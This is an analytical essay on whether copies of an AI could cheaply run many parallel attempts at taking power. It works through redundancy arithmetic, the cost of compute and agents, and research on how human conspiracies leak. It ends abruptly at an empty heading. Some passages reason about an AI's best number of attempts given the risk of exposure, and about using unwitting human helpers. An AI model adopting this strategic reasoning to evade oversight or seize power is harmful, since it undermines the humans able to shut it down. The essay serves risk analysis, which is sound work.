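# Copyable AI instances and the cost of parallel takeover attempts

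## The claim that copying makes extra attempts cheap

A trained AI model is a set of numbers stored on a computer, and anyone who has the numbers and enough hardware can run many copies of the model at once. Some writers on AI risk argue that an AI system seeking power over human society could therefore pursue many plans at the same time and accept that most would fail. Human conspirators usually have to rely on a few plans, because each extra one requires more people and money and increases the danger of betrayal. Such AI systems are hypothetical, but the claim about them depends on ordinary matters, such as the price of running software and the arithmetic of repeated attempts, and researchers can check some of these now.

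### Weights, copies and running costs

Language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and coding agents, read and write text in tokens, units roughly the size of a short word. A model's output for a given input depends on its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that make up the trained model, so copying the weights copies the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download from the internet.

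An instance, or copy, is one running process of a model. It has its own context: the instructions people gave it and whatever it has read or done since it started. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that reasoning gets worse as the context grows, often well before it reaches that limit. A large undertaking may therefore not fit into one instance, which is one reason to run several. Because their contexts differ, two instances with identical weights can know and do different things. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual study, points out that information from an interaction does not automatically become part of the weights, although surrounding software may store it elsewhere.

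Training and running an AI both use compute, which means time on specialised chips. The developer pays for training only once, so the marginal cost of another copy (what one more costs when the first already exists) is the cost of the chips, memory and electricity it uses while it runs. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares the gap between training and running costs to the gap between what Microsoft spent on developing Windows and what it costs him to run it.

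Running copies still costs money, though, and agents are more expensive to run. An agent, as the Singapore Consensus uses the term, plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight, and each step uses tokens. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) describes a cycle in which the model reasons, often over thousands of tokens that the user never sees, requests an action from other software, waits, adds the result to its context and begins again. This cycle can repeat tens to thousands of times. The same paper calls inference, the running of trained models, the dominant cost of deployed AI. It contains no measurements of its own and supports the claim with business deals, such as the $20 billion that Nvidia paid to license Groq's inference-only chip design. It is still a useful reminder that one more copy can be cheap to run even when running a very large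 number of copies is the largest expense.

### Redundancy in a plan of several steps

In the terms of the forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a plan with several steps is conjunctive. Every step has to succeed, so the plan can be no more likely to succeed than its least likely step. A disjunctive outcome needs only one of several conditions to hold, so it is at least as likely as the most likely of them.

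Suppose that a plan has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success regardless of how the others went. With one attempt at each step the plan succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Redundancy means having more attempts than the plan needs, so that one failure does not end it. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds and n the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and so

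chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.5 and n = 5, this gives a 96.9% chance of success at one step. The chance of succeeding at five such steps in a row is 0.969⁵, or about 85%.

| Attempts per step | Attempts in all | Chance that a given step succeeds | Chance that the whole plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50% | 3% |
| 2 | 10 | 75% | 24% |
| 3 | 15 | 88% | 51% |
| 4 | 20 | 94% | 72% |
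| 5 | 25 | 97% | 85% |

Most of the gain comes early, and twenty-five attempts are enough to make an unlikely success likely. The 85% in the table depends on copies passing on their results: when one copy gets through the second step, all the copies waiting at the third must be able to build on its success. If five separate groups of copies each ran the whole plan without helping one another, the chance that at least one would succeed is only 15%, and it would take about sixty such groups to reach 85%.

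Low odds of success require many copies. By the formula, it takes 69 attempts at a 1% chance each to reach even odds on a single step, and no number of copies helps if the chance is zero.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that copying changes the strategic position of an AI then amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. Cost: once a model exists, another running instance is cheap.
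2. Independence: attempts do not fail together, so a cause that defeats one usually leaves the others standing.
3. Unity: the copies want the same thing and work together, passing on what they achieve.
4. Visibility: running more copies adds little exposure, meaning little risk of an event that reveals the whole undertaking to people who can stop it.

The conclusion is that an AI can pursue backup routes to takeover that human conspirators cannot. This comparison also depends on extra routes requiring a lot of resources from people.

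If only one premise is false, the way the argument fails depends on which one it is. If copies turn out to be expensive, the table above still holds, but the AI has to ration its attempts like any well-funded human group. It would add backups for the weakest steps and accept the risk on the rest, and its advantage over people would depend on how much it could spend.

If the copies' attempts are not independent at all, whatever makes one copy fail at a step makes them all fail. Five attempts are then no more likely to succeed than one, and the plan's chance of success returns to 3%, however easy the copies are to make. With partial dependence, the chance is between 3% and 85%.

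If the copies are not united, there will be fewer attempts than running copies, because some copies will do other things. Others may make an attempt but not share the result, which brings the plan down towards the 15% figure for unconnected groups. A copy might also report the others to the humans in charge.

A failure of visibility is the worst of these for the AI, because extra attempts can then lower its chances. If each attempt had a 10% chance of exposing everything, whether or not it succeeded, twenty-five attempts would all stay hidden only about 7% of the time. The chance that the plan both works and stays hidden would fall from 85% to about 6%. With these numbers, the best policy is three attempts per step, which gives about an 11% chance, and every further attempt lowers it. The AI would therefore have reason to limit its attempts however cheap chips became.

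### Who has made the claim, and in what form

The premise that extra copies cost little is the oldest part of the argument. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that an additional copy of an artificial mind would cost close to nothing apart from hardware. Hardware, however, is most of the cost of a copy. Bostrom added in the same passage that it might be more efficient to put all the available computing power into a single large intellect, in which case there would not be many copies.

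Sotala (2012) pointed out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a human worker takes two or even three decades to raise and costs more than $200,000 in the United States for the first 18 years, whereas a digital mind can multiply as fast as hardware becomes available. Large groups of self-interested people also struggle to cooperate even for goals they share, since each member can leave the effort to the others. Sotala came close to the idea of redundancy when he suggested that designers might build minds without self-interest, particularly where many copies existed and the loss of one would not seriously threaten the common purpose. He also noted that the available hardware limits the benefit of copying, and that uploads (digital versions of particular human brains) might cooperate no better than people do.

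Bostrom took up both points in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The research group AI Impacts reprints the relevant pages as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Bostrom describes a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, which would escape the coordination problems of human organisations. A billion copies could synchronise their databases every hour, so that each knew whatever any of them had learned. This is one of the strongest statements of the unity premise, but it is in tension with independence, because copies that share everything they learn will also share mistaken lessons.

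By 2023, researchers were taking this idea into account when testing real systems. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) at the evaluation organisation METR examined whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt when a strategy failed. One reason they gave for the work was that a system's risk is much harder to bound when thousands or millions of copies could run for years. The four agents they tested, which ran on GPT-4 and an early Claude model, could complete only the easiest of twelve tasks. The researchers judged these agents far from the threshold for these abilities but were worried about later systems.

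Karnofsky's 2022 essay is the fullest version of the argument from numbers. He estimates that the compute used to train the first human-level AI could also run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, and he describes how the copies might combine several methods of getting beyond human reach and spread across several bases. He assumes, without arguing for it, that the copies coordinate. The forum post *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* objects that much of the scenario seems to assume a central coordinating body that keeps an up-to-date picture of the world and issues joint plans.

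It is less clear whether Karnofsky supports this claim. The copies in his scenario mostly behave well and wait, as a discontented population does before a revolution. They avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail, because an obvious bid for power could lead humans to shut down the sites that hold most of the servers. Instead, they build up to one well-prepared attempt with enormous resources, which only makes sense if a failed attempt would set them back badly.

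Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the most recent prominent version of this claim. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, which could work independently on unrelated tasks or together as human colleagues do. He compares them to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and supposes that it might divide its efforts among cyber operations, physical research, statecraft and other fields. He thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to try. But Amodei also rejects the assumption that AI models must consistently pursue a single narrow goal, and he reports that they can show different personalities in different circumstances. If he is right, the millions of instances are less likely to act as a unified group.

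The claim that an AI with many copies can tolerate failed attempts appears most plainly in informal discussion on AI-safety forums. One argument there starts with chess programs, which are said to switch from one apparent plan to another between moves, while human players settle on a strategy and keep to it. Human armies and conspiracies need a simple plan that everyone can remember, but an AI with far more working memory might not. It could have a separate plan for every country and run a hundred plans in parallel within one country, infiltrating many organisations and then concentrating on those where it had got furthest.

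A reply from the same discussion is that agents built on language models are particularly weak at planning and at recovering when a plan goes wrong. The first systems able to threaten anyone might therefore struggle to produce good plans. This objection weakens as agents improve, but copying an agent does not remove the work of planning. A hundred copies following one plan all try the same route, so trying a hundred different routes would still require a hundred plans.

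Sotala's later chapter on disjunctive scenarios of catastrophic AI risk surveys the ways things could go wrong, any one of which could be enough for disaster. One can accept that many such routes exist without believing that a single AI could feasibly try more than one or two of them.

### Productive copies and affordable failures

Sienicki and Sienicki argue instead that counting copies is an inadequate measure of what a group of AI systems can do. Copies need computation, energy and maintenance. Useful work often depends on local information, special tools and permissions, which copying the weights does not provide. The outputs of parallel instances may not be independent, their coordination may be unreliable, and systems that share a model may share its vulnerabilities. The argument is conceptual and includes no data on the size of these effects. It applies to three of the four premises,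 all except visibility.

The force of the objection depends on which of two claims it is applied to. Bostrom, Sotala, Karnofsky and Amodei mostly argue that many copies are productive and could together do the work of a large company or a country. That claim depends on total output, and every copy that lacks the right tools or muddles its instructions reduces it. The redundancy claim requires only one success at each step. If twenty-four copies fail and the twenty-fifth succeeds, the step is done, so poor average performance hardly matters. Redundancy also requires far fewer copies, since the example above needs twenty-five attempts, not hundreds of millions of workers. But it is much more sensitive to shared failures. A company whose agents all make the same mistake on a tenth of their tasks still gets the other nine tenths done, but if the mistake falls on a step the plan requires, every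 attempt at that step fails.

*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which agents try to gain computing power and use it to start further agents. When each agent works alone, whether the population keeps growing depends on how capable the individual agents are, not on how many there are at the start. If the agents collaborate, growth continues unchecked once the population exceeds a critical size. Even without collaboration, however, having more agents raises the chance that at least one of many independent attempts succeeds, which matters for a step that needs to succeed only once.

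A software firm that runs a thousand agents on a thousand separate tasks is good evidence that copies are productive, but weak evidence about the value of redundancy in a bid for power. The firm can rerun a failed task at some expense, whereas a failed bid for power may alert the people who can switch off every copy.

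## What another route costs human conspirators

Human conspirators who want to add a route have to find recruits, give them a reason to join (pay, belief or fear), train them and check their work. A route here means a distinct way of reaching their goal or completing a step. The group also risks one of the recruits talking or changing sides. It doesn't have to cover the cost of raising anyone, which Sotala counted, because conspirators recruit adults whom other people have already raised.

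An ordinary employer has most of these costs too, but unlike an illegal group, it can advertise the job openly and sue someone who takes the money and does no work. *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* (Manzi and Calderoni, 2026) describes a long line of research on how the risk of arrest and weak contracts limit the size of criminal organisations and make them harder to coordinate. Much of the difficulty of adding a recruit therefore comes from having to supervise them and from the risk that they will betray the group.

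### Supervision against secrecy

Shapiro, in *The terrorist's dilemma* (2013), studies terrorist groups with agency theory, the economics of getting others to act in one's interest when one cannot fully watch them. He asks whether governments can exploit the tools that leaders use to monitor and discipline members. Boing Boing (2013) summarises his answer. People willing to join such groups tend to be undisciplined and passionate, so successful leaders, from the IRA to al-Qaeda, have kept detailed records of pay, plans and spending. Al-Qaeda carried out audits and wrote employment contracts with rules on vacation. Capturing a leader can then bring down the whole organisation. Leaders accept this risk because loose control is apparently worse for them and leads to overlapping attacks that defeat one another.

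The formula for repeated attempts assumes that one attempt does not spoil the next, but poorly supervised human teams get in each other's way. A group that adds a second team for redundancy therefore has to spend resources keeping it from interfering with the first.

Criminologists describe the same problem as a trade-off between efficiency and security (Morselli et al., 2007). Contact between members speeds up the work but increases the damage that one arrest can do. If twenty-five conspirators all know one another, a single arrest can expose the other twenty-four. If they form five cells of five with no contact between cells, it can expose only four. But sealed cells cannot build on one another's successes, so human conspirators who use them lose most of the benefit of redundancy. In the earlier five-step example, sealing the cells cut the chance of success from 85% to 15%.

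The economists Baccara and Bar-Isaac model this choice in *How to Organize Crime* (2006) and find that either hierarchies or separate cells can be the best way to arrange information in a criminal organisation. In a later paper, *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks* (2008), they make the damage from sharing information depend on the authorities' resources, strategy and interrogation methods, so how risky another route is for the conspirators depends partly on the authorities.

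Business conspiracies face similar difficulties. Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner (1993) studied price-fixing among 40 American makers of heavy electrical equipment in the 1950s, which covered more than 20 product lines. According to OpenScienceASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”*, they examined how the structure of three conspiracies affected the participants' convictions. The switchgear and transformer conspiracies required little information processing, which should have made it easier to limit contact. According to *How a cartel operates*, a study of a graphite electrode cartel, members of such a group have to do more than agree on a price. They also have to share information, make decisions, and reward or punish one another, all in secret.

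It is harder to say which side of the trade-off a group should favour. Manzi and Calderoni simulated drug-trafficking organisations over five years, using data from a police investigation into a Camorra group in Naples. Some of the simulated groups favoured efficiency, some favoured security, and some fell in between. The efficient groups did better when arrests were light, while the secretive groups gained a survival advantage as arrests became heavier and came later. These results are little evidence of whether the trade-off exists, since the simulation's rules already make efficient groups more visible and the data come from a single organisation. They do suggest that no single structure is best against every opponent.

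### The chance that somebody talks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate the risk of a leak to find out whether alleged conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret for so long. His model assumes that members are generally committed to secrecy, but that a leak from any one of them, deliberate or accidental, exposes the whole conspiracy. It leaves out discovery by outsiders.

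Let p be the chance that one person leaks in a given year and N the number of people in the secret. The chance that at least one of them leaks in that year is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. This is the formula for repeated attempts again, except that here every extra person is another chance of failure. Grimes uses this quantity as a yearly rate of exposure, so that over t years

chance of exposure = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]).

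To estimate p, he took three real secrets that came to light and assumed that, by the time each was exposed, the chance of exposure had reached at least 50%. The secrets were PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence.

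| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

Grimes used the lowest rate, about four leaks a year per million people, to be generous to the conspirators. At that rate, a group can keep its chance of exposure under 5% with about 2,500 members for five years, 1,257 for ten years or 251 for fifty. With the FBI rate, the same formula allows only about 42 people for five years.

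For small groups, the chance of a leak depends almost entirely on N multiplied by t, the total number of years that people spend keeping the secret. This allows a rough estimate of how much extra routes add to the risk. If a route requires ten people for five years, one route has about a 1.2% chance of exposure through a leak at the FBI rate, and twenty-five routes, with 250 people, have about a 26% chance. At Grimes's preferred rate, the chance for twenty-five routes is 0.5%. The risk from adding routes is therefore either serious or close to negligible, depending on which of the three cases one trusts.

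Critics soon found a mathematical error. Grimes had also modelled groups that shrink as members die, and in his graphs the chance that exposure had already happened fell after some years. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment by nmrqip (2016) on the journal's website, compared this to dead patients coming back to life if one waits long enough. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula for groups that change in size with one that adds up the risk year by year, and he kept this form in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The results for groups of constant size, including those above, did not change.

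The objections to the data are more serious. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, points out that the 30,000 people counted for PRISM are the NSA's entire staff, though perhaps only hundreds or even tens knew about the programme. The sample contains no small conspiracies and, unavoidably, none that remain secret. The journal's handling editor replied in the comments that three estimates were better than none, and that Grimes had used the lowest.

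In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) adds that the three cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in scientific journals, whereas Edward Snowden took enormous personal risks to expose PRISM. Hagen also reports an objection by the philosopher M Dentith that none of the three men who exposed these affairs had been a conspirator. Hagen notes that they worked for the institutions involved, so they were still insiders of a kind. But the number of people who could discover a secret may depend little on the size of the institution.

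These faults bias the estimate in opposite directions. Counting a whole agency makes each person look more discreet than they were, while leaving out undiscovered secrets makes people look less discreet. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the fitted rate is not much use for predicting what would happen to a particular plot. The general shape of the model is better supported, and even Robbins accepts that a secret becomes very hard to keep when many people share it. When a group adds routes, its risk of exposure may rise more steeply than the formula predicts, because the model gives everyone the same p, while conspirators presumably recruit the people they trust most first.

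Hagen also points out that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their purpose, and exposure afterwards may come too late to matter. This matters more for a bid for power than for a faked moon landing. If the risks are small and everything else is equal, a plot that takes one year is about a fifth as likely to leak as one that takes five. Finishing sooner can therefore offset the added risk of involving some extra people.

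### Human groups that can afford to fail

Whether the extra people are worth their risk also depends on why attempts fail. In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Jones and Olken used assassination attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004 to study how a leader's death affects institutions and war. They compared countries where the leader died with countries where the leader survived, a method that relies on success being partly a matter of chance. If chance plays a large part, a second independent attempt has a real prospect of succeeding after the first fails. But a failed attempt may alert the target, in which case the next attempt is not independent and probably has worse odds.

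Some human groups have carried on through many failures. Morselli and Petit (2007), in *Law-Enforcement Disruption of a Drug Importation Network*, followed a Montreal network during a two-year police investigation. The police seized 11 drug shipments but made no arrests until the final phase, and the network reorganised and became less centralised. However, this police strategy was unusual because it left the smugglers free after each loss. A failed attempt ordinarily puts members in custody, where they may talk. Investigators also intercepted the network's messages for two years while it kept operating, and Morselli and Petit conclude that flexibility, usually seen as a strength, may contribute to a more severe collapse under such intensive control.

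States can do far more because they pay salaries, train people openly and can prosecute those who reveal secrets. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, the liaison between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s, who described how officials divided plans into compartments to limit the harm from any one leak. Prouty also suggested that some of these people were professional keepers of secrets, and that talkative political operatives were a poor guide to their reliability. An armed movement with safe territory can get some of the same benefits. Social Science Space's *Book Review* (2015) reports that Shapiro regards al-Qaeda in Afghanistan before the September 2001 attacks as an exception because it had a degree of security that terrorist groups can no longer count on, and without which they cannot carry out attacks on that scale.

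Small illegal groups usually cannot sustain redundant routes, at least when the police arrest the people who fail. States often can, but a state already has the territory, money and legal authority that a group trying to take power lacks. An AI that started without these things would be in the same position as a small illegal group, except in what it paid for extra workers.

Human recruits bring more than labour. A person who works in an office has a pass, knows how the place runs and has colleagues who trust them, all of which a newcomer might need years to acquire. Recruits with different backgrounds may notice routes that the founders would have missed. They are also likely to make different mistakes, which gives human groups some of the independence that redundancy requires and that copies of one model may lack. Comparing wages with computing costs therefore leaves out part of what a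 recruit contributes.

### When the AI needs human helpers

If an AI's plan needed people for physical work, or for tasks that laws or institutions reserve for humans, the AI would face most of the difficulties described above. It would have to find helpers and pay or persuade them, and they could take the money and do nothing, or go to the police. If each route needed ten people, twenty-five routes would need 250, however many copies of the AI were directing them, and the risk of a leak over five years would again be roughly 0.5% to 26% on Grimes's figures.

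Supervising helpers might be easier for an AI. A human leader has to divide attention among all the recruits, whereas an AI with enough computing power could assign a separate copy to each helper. But this mainly saves the supervisor's time. The messages between a copy and its helper could still be used as evidence, and the helper could still pass them to someone else.

The helpers might not know what they were part of. Dentith notes that people can take part in a conspiracy without realising it, and Grimes counts only those who know enough to expose the deception. The number of people who could leak the plan might therefore be much smaller than the number working on it. But a helper who does not know the purpose cannot adjust sensibly when something unexpected happens, and has no loyalty to the plan to stop them from mentioning an odd job to a friend. Faster thinking by the AI would not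 help much with these problems if each step had to wait for a person to finish the previous one.

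## What another AI instance costs

Where an AI can do a step without human helpers, an extra worker is another running instance. Whether that is cheap depends on whether the price is measured per instance-hour, per attempt or per success. The price of an instance-hour is the cost of running one copy for an hour. The price of an attempt is that hourly price multiplied by the instance-hours the attempt takes. The price of a success also includes the failed attempts. If attempts are long and mostly fail, a success can cost millions of dollars even when an instance-hour costs a few dollars.

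An Anthropic experiment with automated AI researchers cost about $22 per agent-hour, according to the forum discussion *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*. Anthropic charged customers $25 per million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.6, so $22 would buy about 880,000.

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, looked at software tasks that take a person about an hour. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on such a task, which cost $1 to $10, while a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour's work. The comparison holds only for tasks GPT-5 can do. If it succeeded one time in ten and its failures were worthless, each success would cost $10 to $100 on average, and most of the saving would disappear.

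### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

Karnofsky's 2022 estimate concerns the number of copies, and he reached it with a single division. A footnote to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* gives the inputs, which he adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that chips perform), and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Then

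10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time,

and since a year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, this is roughly 300 million years. The developer could spend it on 300 million copies for one year each. If training had taken four months, the same chips could run about 900 million copies during the next four months and then the total would be used up.

The number of copies depends entirely on the ratio of the two inputs, neither of which was measured. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes about a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. Using her central figure for that input alone would reduce the number of copies to 30 million. But he notes that using her central assumptions throughout would give a higher total than his, because he chose his to fit an early arrival of such AI, around 2036. He also treats his total as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to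 rent more hardware and look for ways to use it more efficiently.

The calculation also assumes that all the training chips are free to run copies, and that only their arithmetic speed limits how many they can run. In practice, a chip running an agent often waits for data from memory. Epoch AI assumed that chips running GPT-5 achieved only 5% to 30% of their peak arithmetic speed. If chips do less useful work when running a model than when training it, they will support fewer copies than the calculation suggests.

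A larger objection came with reasoning models, which write out long intermediate text before they answer. OpenAI's o3, announced in late 2024, cost about $3,000 per task at its high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. If the first human-level systems are that expensive to run, their developer will not be able to run hundreds of millions of them. *Scaling inference*, a forum post, predicts that leading models will cost about a thousand times more to deploy than people had expected, which would reduce the number of copies a developer could start as soon as training ended.

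Dividing Karnofsky's figure by a thousand leaves 300,000 copies, far too few to rival the human workforce, so the objection seriously weakens his scenario of AIs that outnumber their opponents. It weakens the argument for redundancy much less, because the five-step plan described earlier needed only twenty-five attempts, which would cost $75,000 even at $3,000 each. The objection would matter for redundancy if each attempt at a real step involved thousands of tasks as hard as an ARC-AGI puzzle was for o3, which is quite possible.

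One reply to the objection is that longer reasoning and additional copies use the same compute, so the developer could run more copies by having each one reason less. This works only if the copies are still good enough at their task with less reasoning.

### How many instances the chips could run

Epoch AI's 2025 article estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware to deploy about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch called the calculation speculative. It began with the roughly 19 trillion tokens that GPT-5 produced each day and divided them by the number that a human worker gets through, which it estimated in two ways:

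- People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. This gives 80 million digital workers.
- On the software tasks, GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do what a person does in eight hours. This gives between 2.4 million and 24 million.

An older method divides the available computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, usually about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. For the same OpenAI chips, it gives around 100,000 workers. Epoch says this is 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its figures imply a factor of about 70. Karnofsky's brain estimate of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would give about 1.2 million workers. Estimates for the same hardware therefore range from 100,000 to 80 million workers, depending on how a worker is defined.

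A digital worker in this sense is a quantity of output, but the number of separate running processes matters more for redundancy. Epoch has since estimated this too. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) count an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind today's coding tools. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, limits how many chips can be made. They therefore used projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 to work out how many chips manufacturers could produce, then multiplied by the number of agents that one chip can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 million to 171 million agents using the best current models. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

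These totals cover all the world's new chips, and slow construction of data centres could delay their use. No single developer would have all of the chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch. A company with a tenth of the hardware in Li and Bye's estimate could run about 3 million to 17 million agents if it used that hardware for nothing else.

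Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents rose by a factor of 4.6 between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit compute rose by a factor of 2.6. The difference came mainly from newer Nvidia chips, which are better suited to agents that keep a long context in memory. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, Epoch checked its method against a real model, Kimi K3, and found that the measured output of Nvidia's GB300 chip was about half of what the method predicted. The report adds that Epoch expects growth to slow, because the step from the older H200 to the GB300 multiplied capacity per chip by eight, while the next step should only slightly more than double it.

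The same compute can run a few fast copies of an AI or many slow ones. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its compute. Fast copies finish a chain of reasoning sooner, which helps when each step depends on the last, while a larger number of slow copies is more useful for trying separate routes.

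These figures don't show that an instance can do a person's job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 it tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. An agent below this standard might still complete some steps of a plan, but it would presumably fail more often, which raises the cost of each success.

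### Falling prices and rising bills

The cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compiled current and past prices for running models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, and found that the price of a given score had fallen by a factor of five to ten a year. A later Epoch study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman found a steeper fall since 2023, about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Both studies measure the cost of reaching a given score, so their results include savings from models that need fewer tokens as well as from cheaper tokens.

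Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of Emberson and Roodman's study, reports that in January 2025 o3 scored 75% on a test of doctoral-level science questions at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. An objection based on what o3 cost in 2024 therefore goes out of date quickly, at least for tasks that o3 could manage.

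The study advises against reading its figures as exact. It has only three years of data, and developers may train models specifically for well-known tests. The method also follows whichever model is cheapest at each moment, but real users do not keep switching. An AI that relied on copies of itself could not switch freely either, because using a cheaper rival model would mean giving up whatever advantage it gained from working with copies.

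Prices fall fastest for the newest abilities. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that, across the five tests in the study, costs fell 66% a quarter just after a level of performance first appeared and 32% a quarter two years later. At the faster rate, an attempt that costs $1 million would cost about $340,000 three months later, so an AI short of compute would have a financial reason to wait. But its opponents could also buy the cheaper ability, and might use it to make the step harder.

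Spending at the frontier, by contrast, has risen. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the progress on tests was possible only with costlier models, and the Hindustan Times article cites a separate Epoch finding that the cost of training leading language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Running costs can rise too. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) had argued that o3's expense made its results less impressive, and many people told him that the price would soon fall. Four months after o3's announcement, he found that the estimated cost of its low setting on ARC-AGI had risen from $20 to $200 per task. He presumed that the cost of the high setting had risen from $3,000 to $30,000.

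Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two explanations for a larger AI bill. Models may be completing bigger tasks, which would also have cost more to give to a person, or they may be using more compute relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Only the second makes AI labour more expensive relative to human labour and so weakens the cost premise. If a task that would take a person a month costs a hundred times as much to run as one that would take two hours, the AI's cost advantage over human labour is about the same for both.

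### Paying for the failures

Suppose an attempt costs $1,000 and has a 2% chance of success. If the AI makes one attempt at a time and stops when one works, it will need fifty attempts on average, at a total cost of $50,000. Counting only the $1,000 spent on the successful run would understate the cost, because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. In general, if attempts are independent and each costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost per success is c ÷ p.

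Running the attempts in parallel saves time but costs more than running them one at a time, because the AI has to decide on the number in advance. A 90% chance of at least one success takes 114 attempts, or $114,000, and the AI pays for all of them even if the third one works. The cost of its successes also includes money spent on steps that turn out to be impossible. If an AI pays for 114 attempts at each of ten problems and can solve only five, the spending on the other five counts too.

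The o3 results show how quickly the cost of extra successes can rise. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* gives o3's ARC-AGI scores as 76% at the low setting and 88% at the high setting. On the original cost estimates, 100 tasks would cost $2,000 at the low setting, or about $26 per solution, and $300,000 at the high setting. The twelve extra solutions would therefore cost nearly $25,000 each. On the revised estimates, all these amounts are ten times higher.

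Much of this expense comes from not knowing which tasks need the extra effort. If someone could check the cheap answers and rerun only the 24 failures at the high setting, the reruns would cost $72,000. If they produced the same twelve extra solutions, each extra solution would cost $6,000. Redundancy is much cheaper when failures are easy to detect, as with a computer program that does not run, than when they are discovered only after other steps have been built on them.

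Charts of such results can make the extra spending look more rewarding than it is. Their cost axis is usually logarithmic, so each equal step to the right means ten times the cost, and a line that climbs steadily represents gains that keep getting more expensive. The Forethought article points out that such a chart makes it hard to tell whether o1, o3's predecessor, did better than brute force, which here means buying more attempts. Its guess is that o1 did, but it says that OpenAI's published data provide little evidence either way.

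There is some evidence that spending more on tokens improves results on tasks that involve a lot of searching. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that the number of tokens used, a measure of how much text the system processed, explained 80% of the variance in results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. The number of tool calls and the choice of model explained most of the rest. But this is a correlation on one kind of task, and it does not show that more tokens would have solved any particular question.

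Even then, Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did. In Emberson and Roodman's later price data, a newer model matched o3's score for less than a five-hundredth of the cost. The number of tokens used may be a fair guide to success among runs of similar models, but it is a poor one between models separated by several years of progress.

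Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with four times for a single agent. Some early versions started 50 subagents for a simple query. A budget for a takeover route therefore has to allow for duplicated work and messages between copies. It also has to allow for interruptions. Anthropic built its system to resume from where an error occurred because restarting from the beginning was expensive.

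### Opportunity cost and a sample budget

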